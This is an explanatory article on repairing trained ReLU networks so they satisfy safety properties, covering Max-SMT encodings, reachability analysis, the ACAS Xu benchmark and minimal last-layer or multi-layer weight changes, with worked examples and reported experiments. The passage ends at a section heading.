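# Repairing trained neural networks with Max-SMT solvers and reachability analysis

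## What does it mean to repair a trained network so that it satisfies a safety property?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a stated property, while keeping as much of its other behaviour as possible. It grew out of neural network verification, which applies the methods engineers use to prove software and chip designs correct. A verifier takes a network and a property, for instance that a collision-avoidance system never reports a clear path when another aircraft is flying straight at it. It either proves that the property holds for every input in question or returns an input for which it fails. An engineer could fix an ordinary program by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but a trained network consists of thousands or billions of numbers that no person chose, and the failing input doesn't show which of them to change or by how much. Repair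 methods search for those changes automatically.

### Networks and linear regions

Most of those numbers are weights. A network passes its input through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the parameters, in small steps that reduce the network's error on a set of examples. In most work on repair, the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

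Two ReLU nodes are enough to show much of what matters. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 3.

For x up to 1, the second node outputs zero, so y = x. Above 1, both nodes are active, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to −1 at x = 3, so the outputs fill the interval [−1, 1].

The intervals [0, 1] and [1, 3] are the linear regions of this network, the parts of its input space on which it computes a single affine function (a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input). In larger ReLU networks, the regions are flat-sided bodies called polytopes, each belonging to one pattern of active and inactive nodes. Repair is hard because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and because the weights determine the regions as well as the functions on them. Changing the −2 changes the slope of the right-hand line but leaves the turning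 point in place. Replacing x − 1 by 2x − 1 also changes the slope, but moves the turning point from 1 to 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this double effect "coupling" and give it as the reason a direct search for new weights becomes infeasible even on networks with very few nodes.

### Properties, counterexamples and repairs

A safety property consists of a set of inputs and a set of outputs forbidden for those inputs. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues define the input set as a box, with lower and upper bounds on each input, and the forbidden outputs by linear inequalities. Suppose the small network is safe if y ≥ −0.5 for every x in [0, 3]. The right-hand line, 2 − x, drops below −0.5 when x exceeds 2.5. Every x in (2.5, 3] is therefore a counterexample, an input from the property's input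 set for which the network gives a forbidden output. The set of all counterexamples is called the unsafe input set.

Verification checks whether a network with fixed weights has a counterexample to the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks, so every known algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case.

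Repair means finding new values for the weights that leave no counterexample. Let w be the weight that is now −2. On the right-hand region, y = x + w(x − 1). For any w below −1, y is lowest at x = 3, where it equals 3 + 2w. The property requires 3 + 2w ≥ −0.5, so w must be at least −1.75. Changing the weight from −2 to −1.75 is just enough, because the output is then exactly −0.5 at x = 3 and higher everywhere else.

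Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, formulate repair in general as the optimisation problem of finding parameters θ that minimise J(θ), such that every input in the property's input set yields a permitted output. Minimising J is meant to preserve the network's performance on its original task. J can be the network's error on its training data, or the distance between the new parameters and the old.

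These two readings of "as little change as possible" can favour different repairs, and they do in this example. Raising the weight on ReLU(x) from 1 to 7/6, with the −2 left alone, also makes the output at x = 3 exactly −0.5. This moves the weight by only about 0.17, against 0.25 for the first repair, but it changes the output more. It shifts y across the whole input range, by 0.25 on average, whereas moving −2 to −1.75 shifts y by about 0.17 on average and leaves it unchanged below x = 1. Methods that promise a minimal repair usually minimise the change in parameters, so they may not find the repair that changes the network's behaviour least.

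Verification and repair also differ in theoretical complexity. Verification means deciding whether some input violates the property. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair as deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make the property hold for all inputs in the set. Repair is harder to classify as a simple search because any candidate weights must work for every input. If the new values come from a finite grid, repair is in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The paper conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in that class.

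### ACAS Xu

The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. As Katz and colleagues recount, development had focused on a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. The developers explored replacing it with neural networks and arrived at an array of 45 networks that needs less than 3 MB.

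Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft and an intruder. Two of them determine which network is used: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, for a total of 300 ReLUs, and a little over 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

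Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for these networks. The third, φ₃, covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" not be the network's advice. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

An angle ψ close to π means the two aircraft point at each other. An output is forbidden if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, a condition that consists of four linear inequalities.

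The Reluplex verifier proved φ₃ for all 42 networks it checked against that property. After about eleven hours, it also found a counterexample to φ₈, which applies to a single network. That network is used when the last advisory was "weak left" and vertical separation is large, and φ₈ requires it to output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict".

Verifying these networks has since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 186 checks drawn from the ten properties and the 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved all 186 and found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

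Some of the failures are debatable. Property φ₂ says that when the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested violate it, but reported that this was later judged acceptable because the networks lean strongly towards repeating the previous advisory. Papers on repair still count these networks as unsafe. Yang and colleagues put the number of unsafe networks at 35 out of 45, and φ₂ alone could account for almost all of them. The value of a repair depends on the property it enforces, and many repairs on this benchmark remove behaviour that the people who wrote the property were prepared to tolerate.

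### Solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas that contain arithmetic, such as "p < q or p + q = 3". Verification can be written directly as such a formula. For the small network, the constraints are a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = a − 2b, 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y < −0.5, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. It may return x = 3, y = −1, which is a counterexample. For a safe network, it would report that no such values exist, which proves the network safe.

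Inside the solver, one component chooses among the logical alternatives and another checks whether the resulting arithmetic has a solution. Each ReLU adds a choice between active and inactive, so the solver may spend a long time searching through the 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and two other solvers solved two each. Reluplex, which has a built-in rule for ReLUs and delays the choice between active and inactive for as long as possible, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

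Max-SMT adds preferences to SMT. Hard constraints must hold, while each soft constraint carries a penalty, or weight, for breaking it. The solver looks for a solution that satisfies all the hard constraints with the smallest total penalty. *Incomplete SMT Techniques for Solving Non-Linear Formulas over the Integers* (2020) describes a hard constraint as a soft one of infinite weight. *Unifying Framework for Optimizations in non-boolean Formalisms* (2022) discusses a small example from the makers of νZ, the optimising extension of Z3. In slightly changed notation, p and q are integers, and the hard constraint is that if p < q then p > 0. One soft constraint is p < q, with a penalty of 3, and the other is p ≤ 0, with a penalty of 5. The hard constraint rules out satisfying both, so the solver breaks the one with the smaller penalty and returns a solution such as p = 0, q = 0, with a total penalty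 of 3.

Repair needs the smallest change, but a single soft constraint can't minimize a quantity because it only holds or fails. *SaDe* (2021), a paper on learning models under constraints, describes using several soft constraints, each requiring the quantity to stay below a different threshold. In the small example, the hard constraint is w ≥ −1.75, and the soft constraints could require w to move by less than 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Since w has to move by at least 0.25, the solver breaks the first two, satisfies the rest and returns a change of at least 0.25 but less than 0.3. Thresholds spaced more closely would narrow this range. Some solvers can minimize a quantity without thresholds set in advance. In the basic scheme that *On Optimization Modulo Theories, MaxSMT and Sorting Networks* (2017) describes, the solver finds any solution, adds a constraint that the next one must be better,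 and repeats until no better solution exists.

### Reachable sets

The other family of tools computes with whole sets of inputs. A network's reachable set is all the outputs it can produce from a given input set. For the small network with inputs in [0, 3], it is [−1, 1]. A network satisfies a property exactly when its reachable set and the forbidden outputs do not overlap. Here they overlap from −1 up to −0.5, and tracing that overlap back through the line 2 − x gives the inputs above 2.5. Yang and colleagues do the same for ACAS Xu, one convex piece at a time, to find the exact set of unsafe inputs for a network with 300 ReLUs.

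Computing the reachable set exactly takes a lot of computation, so many tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and perhaps some outputs that the network never produces. The crudest kind tracks a separate interval for each node. With x in [0, 3], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 3] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [−4, 3]. These bounds on y are correct but loose, because they allow the first node to be at its minimum while the second is at its maximum, which is impossible for any single x. If an over-approximation contains no forbidden outputs, the network is safe, but if it contains some, the result is inconclusive because the network may never produce them.

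The looseness matters more for repair than for verification. The lower bound on y is 2w, so making the interval bound clear the threshold requires raising w to −0.25. That change is seven times as large as the property requires, and it raises the output at x = 3 from −1 to 2.5. Most tools use much tighter approximations, but Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about repair by over-approximation on large input sets, where errors accumulate from node to node and the correction can make the network much less accurate.

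### Why retraining on counterexamples does not settle the matter

One way to repair a network is to train it on the counterexamples, either by adding them to the training data with the correct outputs and training again, or by fine-tuning the finished network on them alone. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address the discrepancy for φ₈. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that the original data may be private or lost, that full retraining can introduce new errors, and that fine-tuning on a small set tends to make a network forget what it had learned.

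Training on counterexamples also faces a logical objection that better data would not remove. Suppose the verifier returns x = 2.6, where the small network's output is −0.6, and training stops as soon as that input is correct. The weight w is then −1.9375. Every input above 2.6 is still unsafe, and at x = 3 the output is −0.875. Suppose the next counterexample is 2.8. Correcting it changes w to about −1.83 and leaves every input above 2.8 unsafe. Each round moves the edge of the unsafe set only as far as the latest counterexample. If the verifier had returned x = 3 first, one correction would have been enough, but only because the output happens to be lowest there. On a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, nobody can find the worst point by inspection, and it may move when the weights change.

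Boetius and colleagues describe a property as placing one constraint on the weights for every input in its set, and hence infinitely many constraints. A list of counterexamples enforces only finitely many of these, so weights that satisfy them can still violate others. Many repair methods run the verifier again after each round of training, but then the guarantee comes from the verifier, and whether the loop terminates is a separate question.

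Experiments partly support this objection. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to make a classifier of handwritten digits correct along whole lines of images, each running from a clean digit to the same digit in fog. Fine-tuning usually corrected every sampled point on the lines, but this did not show that the points in between were correct. It did worse on ACAS Xu. They took the network that violates φ₈ and sampled points from ten two-dimensional slices of its input space that contained violations. The original network was wrong on 3 of the sampled points. After fine-tuning, it was wrong on 181, and it also failed on 650 of 5,466 other points that it had previously got right. However, fine-tuning corrected all but 216 of another 5,466 counterexamples that were not used in training. The ACAS Xu result also comes from only one network, and Sotoudeh and Thakur, who were proposing a rival method, chose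 the training settings through a small manual search. A longer search might have found better settings, but it would still have shown the network to be correct only at the points tested.

Researchers have taken two main routes to a guarantee that covers the whole input set. The first uses a constraint solver to find new weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, called this task "patching" and stated it as a Max-SMT problem, in which a few weights change so that the network behaves correctly on entire regions of its input space. The second route keeps gradient descent, the ordinary method of training, but changes what it trains on. Reachability analysis computes the set of unsafe inputs, and training moves the network's outputs on that set towards safe values. The two steps repeat until the analysis finds no unsafe inputs.

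## How is the search for new weights put to a Max-SMT solver?

In verification, the weights are constants and the solver looks for an input. In repair, the weights become unknowns too, and the solver has to find values for them that work for every input in the property's input set. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, write this as a formula with two quantifiers:

∃ŵ ∀x: C_in(x) ⟹ C_out(f_ŵ, x)

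In words, there are weights ŵ such that, for every x in the input set, the network with those weights gives a permitted output. For the small network y = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 1), with the output weight w free, the formula becomes

∃w ∀x ∈ [0, 3]: ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 1) ≥ −0.5.

The solver has to eliminate x from the repair formula, leaving an equivalent condition on w alone. Here that condition is w ≥ −1.75. A verifier avoids the "for every" by searching for a single counterexample, but this doesn't work for repair because the formula starts with ∃w. Negating it gives "for every w there is a bad x", which still mixes the two quantifiers. The solver also can't treat w and x alike, because it could then return w = −2 and x = 0, the old weight and an input on which it happens to be safe.

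Cohen and Stricman give the encoding for a network with two inputs, one ReLU and two outputs. The property requires the first output to exceed the second whenever the first input lies between 0 and 0.5. They free one weight and one bias in the output layer and treat every other parameter as a constant. The formula consists of an if-then-else expression for the ReLU, one equation for each output, and the property itself. If the solver reports that the formula has no solution, no values of those two parameters can repair the network, and the engineer has to free different parameters or more of them.

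### Why this is harder than verification

Repair is a search for new weights, and checking each candidate requires a second hard search to verify the new network. Cohen and Stricman state without proof that this makes repair complete for Σ₂, the level above NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives that result only for weights on a finite grid. For arbitrary real weights, it gives an upper bound of ∃∀ℝ, a class that covers formulas built from polynomials with the same two-quantifier form as Σ₂, and conjectures that this bound is also tight. If so, Σ₂ probably understates the difficulty of the repair Cohen and Stricman attempt, which uses real-valued weights.

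Sotoudeh and Thakur noted in 2019 that a solver such as Z3 could handle their Max-SMT version of the problem in theory but not in practice, and gave three reasons.

One difficulty is the branching in the ReLUs, which already slows verification. The problem is worse in repair because the boundaries between linear regions can move as the weights change.

The solver must also choose the weights while x ranges over infinitely many inputs, which makes the arithmetic non-linear even with one free weight. In verification of the small network, the second node contributes −2(x − 1), which is linear in x. Repair replaces the fixed weight −2 with an unknown w, so the node contributes w(x − 1), which multiplies two unknowns.

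The last reason is that weights in successive layers multiply each other. Suppose the weight inside the second node is also free, so that the node computes ReLU(vx − 1). When the node is active, it contributes wvx − w, and wvx is a product of three unknowns. Each further layer with free weights can raise the degree by one.

The products of unknowns can make a problem hard even without ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers networks whose nodes pass on their weighted sums unchanged. When the weights are fixed, the standard verification problems for these networks can be solved in polynomial time. When the weights can vary, even within very narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights and input produces a given output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The theorem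 is about faults in stored weights, and its proof needs some weights to appear on two connections each, as weights in convolutional networks do. It shows that removing the ReLUs would not make a search over weights easy, though it doesn't settle the complexity of repair.

A solver therefore needs non-linear real arithmetic instead of linear. For this, Z3 uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space of all the variables into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Cohen and Strichman also tried other methods to eliminate the quantifiers before calling the solver, but these failed even on their small networks.

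Restricting the problem can remove each difficulty. Checking only a finite list of inputs removes the "for every" quantifier, and changing only one layer removes the products of unknown weights from different layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur restricted the change until every constraint became linear. Cohen and Stricman kept the general formula but allowed very few weights to change at a time.

### Keeping the old behaviour

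The formula so far requires only safety. In the small example, many useless networks would satisfy the property, such as one that always outputs zero. In Max-SMT, the property is a hard constraint, and soft constraints describe the behaviour worth keeping.

Suppose the soft constraints require the output of the small network to stay within 0.1 of its original value at x = 0.5, 1 and 2, where the original outputs are 0.5, 1 and 0. Changing w from −2 to −1.75 leaves the outputs at 0.5 and 1 unchanged and raises the output at 2 to 0.25, so it satisfies two of the three constraints. Adding 0.5 to the output bias also makes the network safe, but it raises every output by 0.5 and satisfies none of them. A Max-SMT solver that could choose between these two repairs would pick the first.

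The quality of a Max-SMT repair depends heavily on the choice of soft constraints, because good and bad weights can satisfy the same number of them. With only w free, every safe value of w satisfies the constraints at 0.5 and 1 and breaks the one at 2. A weight of 50 therefore satisfies two of the three, just like −1.75, although it gives an output of 103 at x = 3. Adding a looser constraint, such as keeping the output at x = 2 within 0.3 of its old value, would rule out weights like 50.

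It also depends on which weights are free. Changing the output weights and bias in any combination cannot satisfy all three constraints. The points 1, 2 and 3 lie in the same linear region, so the output at 3 is always twice the output at 2 minus the output at 1. If the soft constraints hold, that is at most 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7, which is unsafe. Freeing the weights and biases inside the two nodes gives a better answer:

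y = ReLU(2 − x) − 2·ReLU(1 − x).

This network matches the original from 0 to 2 and outputs zero from 2 to 3, so it is safe and satisfies all three constraints. Its output weights are still 1 and −2, but the inner weights and biases have each changed by 2, so a method that minimises the change in parameters would not choose it. Freeing more weights allows better repairs, but it also brings back the products that make the problem hard for the solver.

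### Experiments with Z3

Cohen and Stricman first tried the bare formula on a classifier with two inputs and eight ReLU nodes, trained on the four corners of a square with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. The property required every point within a distance of 8 of one corner, measured as the sum of the two coordinate differences, to receive that corner's class. Allowed to change one weight and one bias, Z3 found a network that satisfied the property, but the boundary between the classes changed a great deal elsewhere. Requiring the network to classify the four corners as before preserved part of the original boundary.

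For the main experiments they repaired two networks, again with two inputs and two classes. XOR-B has one hidden layer of 4 ReLUs and 22 parameters in total. Blobs has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each and 162 parameters. Each network had to satisfy two properties of the same kind as before, but with a distance of 5, and originally violated both. In each trial they freed a particular weight or group of weights and called Z3, with a limit of 600 seconds per trial. The computer had a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory.

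They compared three kinds of soft constraint. The simplest requires the network to classify a training sample correctly. The second divides the area around the training data into a grid and requires each cell to keep the class that the original network gives to at least two of three points in it. The third divides the plane into Voronoi cells, each made up of the points closest to one sample point, and requires each cell to keep the class of its sample.

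The solver took far less time with samples than with grid or Voronoi cells. On the first XOR-B property with one free weight, 66 trials with samples took 32 seconds in total. The grid cells took 6,397 seconds for 44 trials, and the Voronoi cells took 13,994 seconds for 44 trials, half of which ran out of time. The best repairs were about equally accurate, at 86.9% with samples and 86.0% with either kind of cell. Most of the difference in time is probably because a constraint on a sample fixes x and leaves only the weights unknown, whereas a constraint on a cell covers infinitely many inputs.

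Cohen and Stricman set a threshold for the number of satisfied soft constraints, such as 750 out of 1,562, and accepted any solution that reached it. They raised the threshold after each success and stopped when Z3 found that no solution could reach it or ran out of time. True maximisation would continue until the solver had proved that no solution satisfies more constraints. When thresholds are as far apart as 1,000 and 1,500, success at the first and failure at the second shows only that the maximum lies between them.

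With a low threshold, the solver can also return a poor network. When Cohen and Stricman freed pairs of weights to repair the first XOR-B property and required just one sample to be correct, the repaired networks had an average accuracy of 65.9%. Raising the threshold to 1,500 samples raised the average to 97.0%. The best network's accuracy rose only from 99.2% to 99.3%, because with 231 pairs to try, a good repair had already been found by chance at the lower threshold. These accuracies combine the training set, the test set and a set of random points labelled by the original network.

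The number of free weights mattered more. On the same property, the best repair with one free weight was 86.9% accurate, while the best with two was 99.3% accurate, close to the original network's 99.5%. Solving for two weights took much longer. Summed over all thresholds, the solver times that Cohen and Stricman report come to less than seven minutes for single weights and more than 25 hours for pairs.

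They compared their method with a simple loop that verifies the network, adds 200 points from the property's input set and 200 from the original training data, retrains, and verifies again. Such a loop may never finish, so they limited it to 20 rounds. The table shows the loop's accuracy beside that of the best network from the solver.

| Network and property | Before repair | Best solver trial | Verify-and-retrain loop |
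|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-B, first | 99.5% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| XOR-B, second | 99.5% | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| XOR-B, both | 99.5% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Blobs, first | 100% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Blobs, second | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Blobs, both | 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The solver did better in all six cases, by 2 to 3.5 percentage points, but it could take tens of thousands of seconds, whereas the loop took a few tens of seconds at most. The comparison also favours the solver, because its figure is the best of many trials and the loop's comes from a single run. The accuracy used to pick the best trial was measured on data that included the test set, so some of the advantage may come from selection. Cohen and Stricman think it very likely that further tuning would improve the loop.

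Cohen and Stricman's way of choosing weights does not scale either. XOR-B has 231 pairs of weights, and Blobs has 13,041. If the solver used the full 600 seconds on every pair in Blobs, trying them all at a single threshold would take about 90 days. An ACAS Xu network, with some 13,000 parameters, has about 85 million pairs. To repair both Blobs properties at once, Cohen and Stricman took the five best single weights for each property and tried only the 45 pairs among those ten weights.

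They also propose a more general shortcut, which is to drop any weight that cannot repair the network alone and build larger groups only from the rest. Their results suggest that this would miss many repairs. When both XOR-B properties had to hold, with the lowest threshold, only 5 of the 22 weights worked alone. The shortcut would therefore try only the 10 pairs these form, yet Z3 found repairs for 119 pairs. At most 95 of the 119 can contain a weight that works alone, so in at least 24 of them neither weight could repair the network by itself.

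### Have the limits moved since 2022?

Cohen and Stricman say their method can handle up to a few hundred parameters, and they left ACAS Xu for future work. No later work appears to have solved the same general formula for substantially larger networks. Researchers still use the solvers, but now give them a smaller part of the problem.

One approach uses the solver only for the last layer. *DeepSaDe* (2023) trains a network under constraints, using a Max-SMT solver to set the last layer's weights and gradient descent to set the others. The output depends directly only on the last layer, so enforcing the constraint there is enough, and the weights the solver chooses never multiply each other. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to trained networks. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values that enter the last layer, then looks for the smallest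 change to that layer's weights and biases that satisfies the property for all values within the bounds. The solver doesn't have to handle the rest of the network, but loose bounds can force a larger change than the property requires.

Other methods use a solver to find counterexamples but not to choose the new weights. In the 2025 conference paper *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues use a solver to search for two people who differ in a protected attribute, such as race, and receive different predictions. Their program then finds the nodes that respond most differently to the two people and adjusts those nodes' weights by a fixed rule, starting from the last layer. The solver confirms that the final network is fair. They report repairing every network they tried, with a loss of accuracy below 2.27%.

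Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026) knew of only two earlier frameworks that could guarantee general properties of neural networks. One solves a quantified SMT problem during training, and the other combines a search for counterexamples with gradient descent. Their paper, *SMiLE*, extends the second because it offered better trade-offs. Their networks contain two simple models that set lower and upper limits on the values passed to the final layer. The search for counterexamples covers only these models and the final layer, so the main network can be as complex as the designer likes. However, the method may correct violations that the full network would never produce.

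Z3 can also check an existing change to a network. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) converts every weight to an exact fraction and uses Z3 to prove that an edit has the intended effect on a whole region of inputs. In one deliberately constructed case, Z3 proved a claim that holds with no margin, but the running program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ because computers round their arithmetic. The same problem can affect repairs, since the smallest sufficient change often leaves the network exactly at the limit. In the small example, w = −1.75 gives an output of exactly −0.5 at x = 3. Requiring y ≥ −0.49 instead would leave some room for rounding.

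Quantised networks, which store each weight in a few bits, and binarised networks, which allow only the weights −1 and 1, might be easier to repair because a solver could replace real arithmetic with logic. Cohen and Stricman considered binarised networks for this reason. In *Incorrect by Construction* (2020), Z3 adjusts a network's biases so that the network gives chosen outputs on particular examples, and Cohen and Stricman report that the search uses a quantised version of the network. But the list of examples is finite, so the formula contains no universal quantifier ("for every").

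Solvers for binarised networks have improved. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) extends an existing SAT solver to handle the constraints of such networks without first breaking them down into ordinary logical clauses. The extended solver checks properties of networks whose weights are already fixed. A search for new weights would still need both quantifiers, although over true-or-false values instead of real numbers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) produces exact repairs for one class of controllers built from lookup tables, but it does so by adding a patch to the circuit.

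Coarser arithmetic doesn't make the worst case easy either. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verification is PSPACE-complete when the network computes in finite-width arithmetic and the property uses operations on individual bits. PSPACE contains both NP and Σ₂. Rounding the result of a real-valued search can't replace searching among the coarse weights, because the rounded network may violate the property that the unrounded one satisfied.

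The largest recent result on quantised networks does not use a solver. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) gave language models the weights of an image classifier with 20,000 parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Blobs. Rounding the weights to 4 bits had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it to 77.95% by balancing the rounding errors within each small block of weights, without running any code. This method restores accuracy on test images but does not enforce a property on every input in a set, which the second quantifier in Cohen and Stricman's formula requires.

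## How do solvers find a small change that corrects particular inputs?

When the inputs to correct form a finite list, the repair formula doesn't need "for every x". Each listed input adds a constraint with numbers in place of x, so only the weights are unknown. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) calls this pointwise repair. The guarantee usually covers only the listed inputs.

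Suppose the list for the small network contains only x = 3, where the output is −1 and should be at least −0.5. The two ReLU nodes output 3 and 2 for this input, so the property becomes a single linear inequality, 3u + 2w + c ≥ −0.5, where u and w are the output weights and c is the output bias.

### Changing the last layer

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, apply this to networks of any depth. If only the last layer may change, the earlier layers' outputs for each listed input stay the same, so the solver can treat them as constants. No ReLU follows the last layer, so each network output is a linear function of the unknown weights, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

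To find the smallest change, Goldberger and colleagues measure size as either the largest change to any one weight (the L∞ norm) or the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs (the L1 norm). For the L∞ norm, they add an unknown M, require every change to lie between −M and M, and minimise M. This gives a linear program, in which a linear quantity is minimised subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems quickly even with many unknowns.

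In a worked example, the input (3, 4) produces the values 0 and 2 in the hidden layer and scores of −2 and 2 for two classes. The first score should be at least as high as the second. Only the weights that multiply the 2 affect the scores, because the other hidden value is 0. These weights are −1 and 1, so their changes, w₃ and w₄, must satisfy 2(−1 + w₃) ≥ 2(1 + w₄). If M is the largest absolute change to any weight, its smallest possible value is 1, with w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1. Both scores are then zero, so a practical repair would also need the first score to exceed the second by a small margin.

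The two norms lead to different repairs. At x = 3 in the small network, the smallest L∞ change raises u, w and c by 1/12 each. The smallest L1 change raises only u, by 1/6, because u multiplies the largest value.

Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 150 nodes. The classifier had 100 watermarks, which are secret images that an owner trains a classifier to label in an unexpected way, as proof of ownership. The solver had to change the classifier's answer on one or more watermarks. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on ordinary digits afterwards.

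| Watermarks removed | Smallest L∞ change | Smallest L1 change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | not tried |
| 100 | 5% | not tried |

For one watermark, the L∞ repair changed almost all of the 1,500 weights in the last layer slightly, while the L1 repair changed a single weight by about 35. The L1 repairs did less damage on average, but the worst repair for a single watermark cut accuracy to 56%. Watermarks are an unusually hard test, because the network was deliberately trained to give those labels. Even so, making each repair in the table as small as possible by its own measure did not protect the rest of the network's behaviour.

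The L1-norm experiments stopped at five watermarks because they used a slower solver. Adding one unknown per weight would have kept the L1 problem linear too.

### Changing an earlier layer

If the change is in an earlier layer, its effect still has to pass through ReLUs, so the solver must again branch on whether each one is active. Goldberger and colleagues handle this with an ordinary verifier. For a fixed input, they build a new network that takes the weight changes as input and outputs the scores the modified network would give. The verifier can then find a repair by searching for weight changes that produce the desired kind of output.

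The query limits every change to between −δ and δ. If the verifier finds a repair, the search continues with a smaller δ, and if it proves that none exists, the search continues with a larger one. Halving the remaining range each time brings the result as close as desired to the smallest change. With several listed inputs, the new network contains one copy of the later layers for each of them, so the queries soon require a lot of computation. Tao and colleagues note that the problem remains NP-hard even when only one layer may change.

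Changing an earlier layer can allow a smaller repair. If the first score in the worked example must exceed the second by 0.1, changing the last layer requires an M of 1.025, whereas changing the first layer requires only about 0.72. The first-layer change turns off the one active hidden node and turns on another.

Tao and colleagues avoid the branching by requiring each ReLU to stay in its current state for each listed input. Every constraint is then linear again, and they can also let the solver change the biases of all later layers without creating products of unknowns. However, the solver can miss repairs. In the worked example, the first hidden node would have to stay off. The scores would then be −v and v for some v that cannot be negative, so no change to the first layer's weights could make the first score higher. Letting the solver also change the output biases makes a repair possible.

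Goldberger and colleagues also tried to make an ACAS Xu network satisfy a whole property. They found the smallest change to the last layer that corrected one counterexample, ran a verifier on the changed network, added the next counterexample to the list and repeated the process. No change moved any weight by more than about 0.003. They stopped the experiment after several days, while the verifier was still checking the network after the third change. The counterexamples lay far apart, so correcting one did little to correct the others. Today's verifiers are much faster and would probably get through many more rounds.

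### Changing several layers

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid products of unknown weights by splitting the network in two and choosing new values for the nodes at the split. One solver call changes a layer in the front half so that it produces those values for the listed inputs, and another changes a layer in the back half so that it turns them into the right answers. Their program, 3M-DNN, varies the values at the split in fixed steps and keeps the smallest repair it finds before time runs out. Every repair it returns corrects the listed inputs, but it may miss the smallest one because there are infinitely many values to try.

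Refaeli and Katz give the example of a network that produces scores of 11 and −11 for an input when the second should be higher. The smallest repair to a single layer changes one weight by 2.21 and produces −11.1 and −11. A repair to two layers changes the weights by a total of 2.11 and produces 1 and 1.1. Refaeli and Katz prefer the two-layer repair because they expect a smaller change in the weights to affect the network's behaviour less. On this input, however, both repairs change the two scores by a combined 22.1.

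Changing two layers instead of one also brought only a slight gain in their main experiment, on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 nodes. Over 2,000 repairs of a single image each, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and accuracy averaged 93.97% with two and 93.94% with one. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. In a single trial with three layers and an hour of computing, the largest change was 0.25, about eight times the two-layer average. The program moved the values at the cut in steps of 0.5, so a finer search might do better.

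### Choosing the weights before solving

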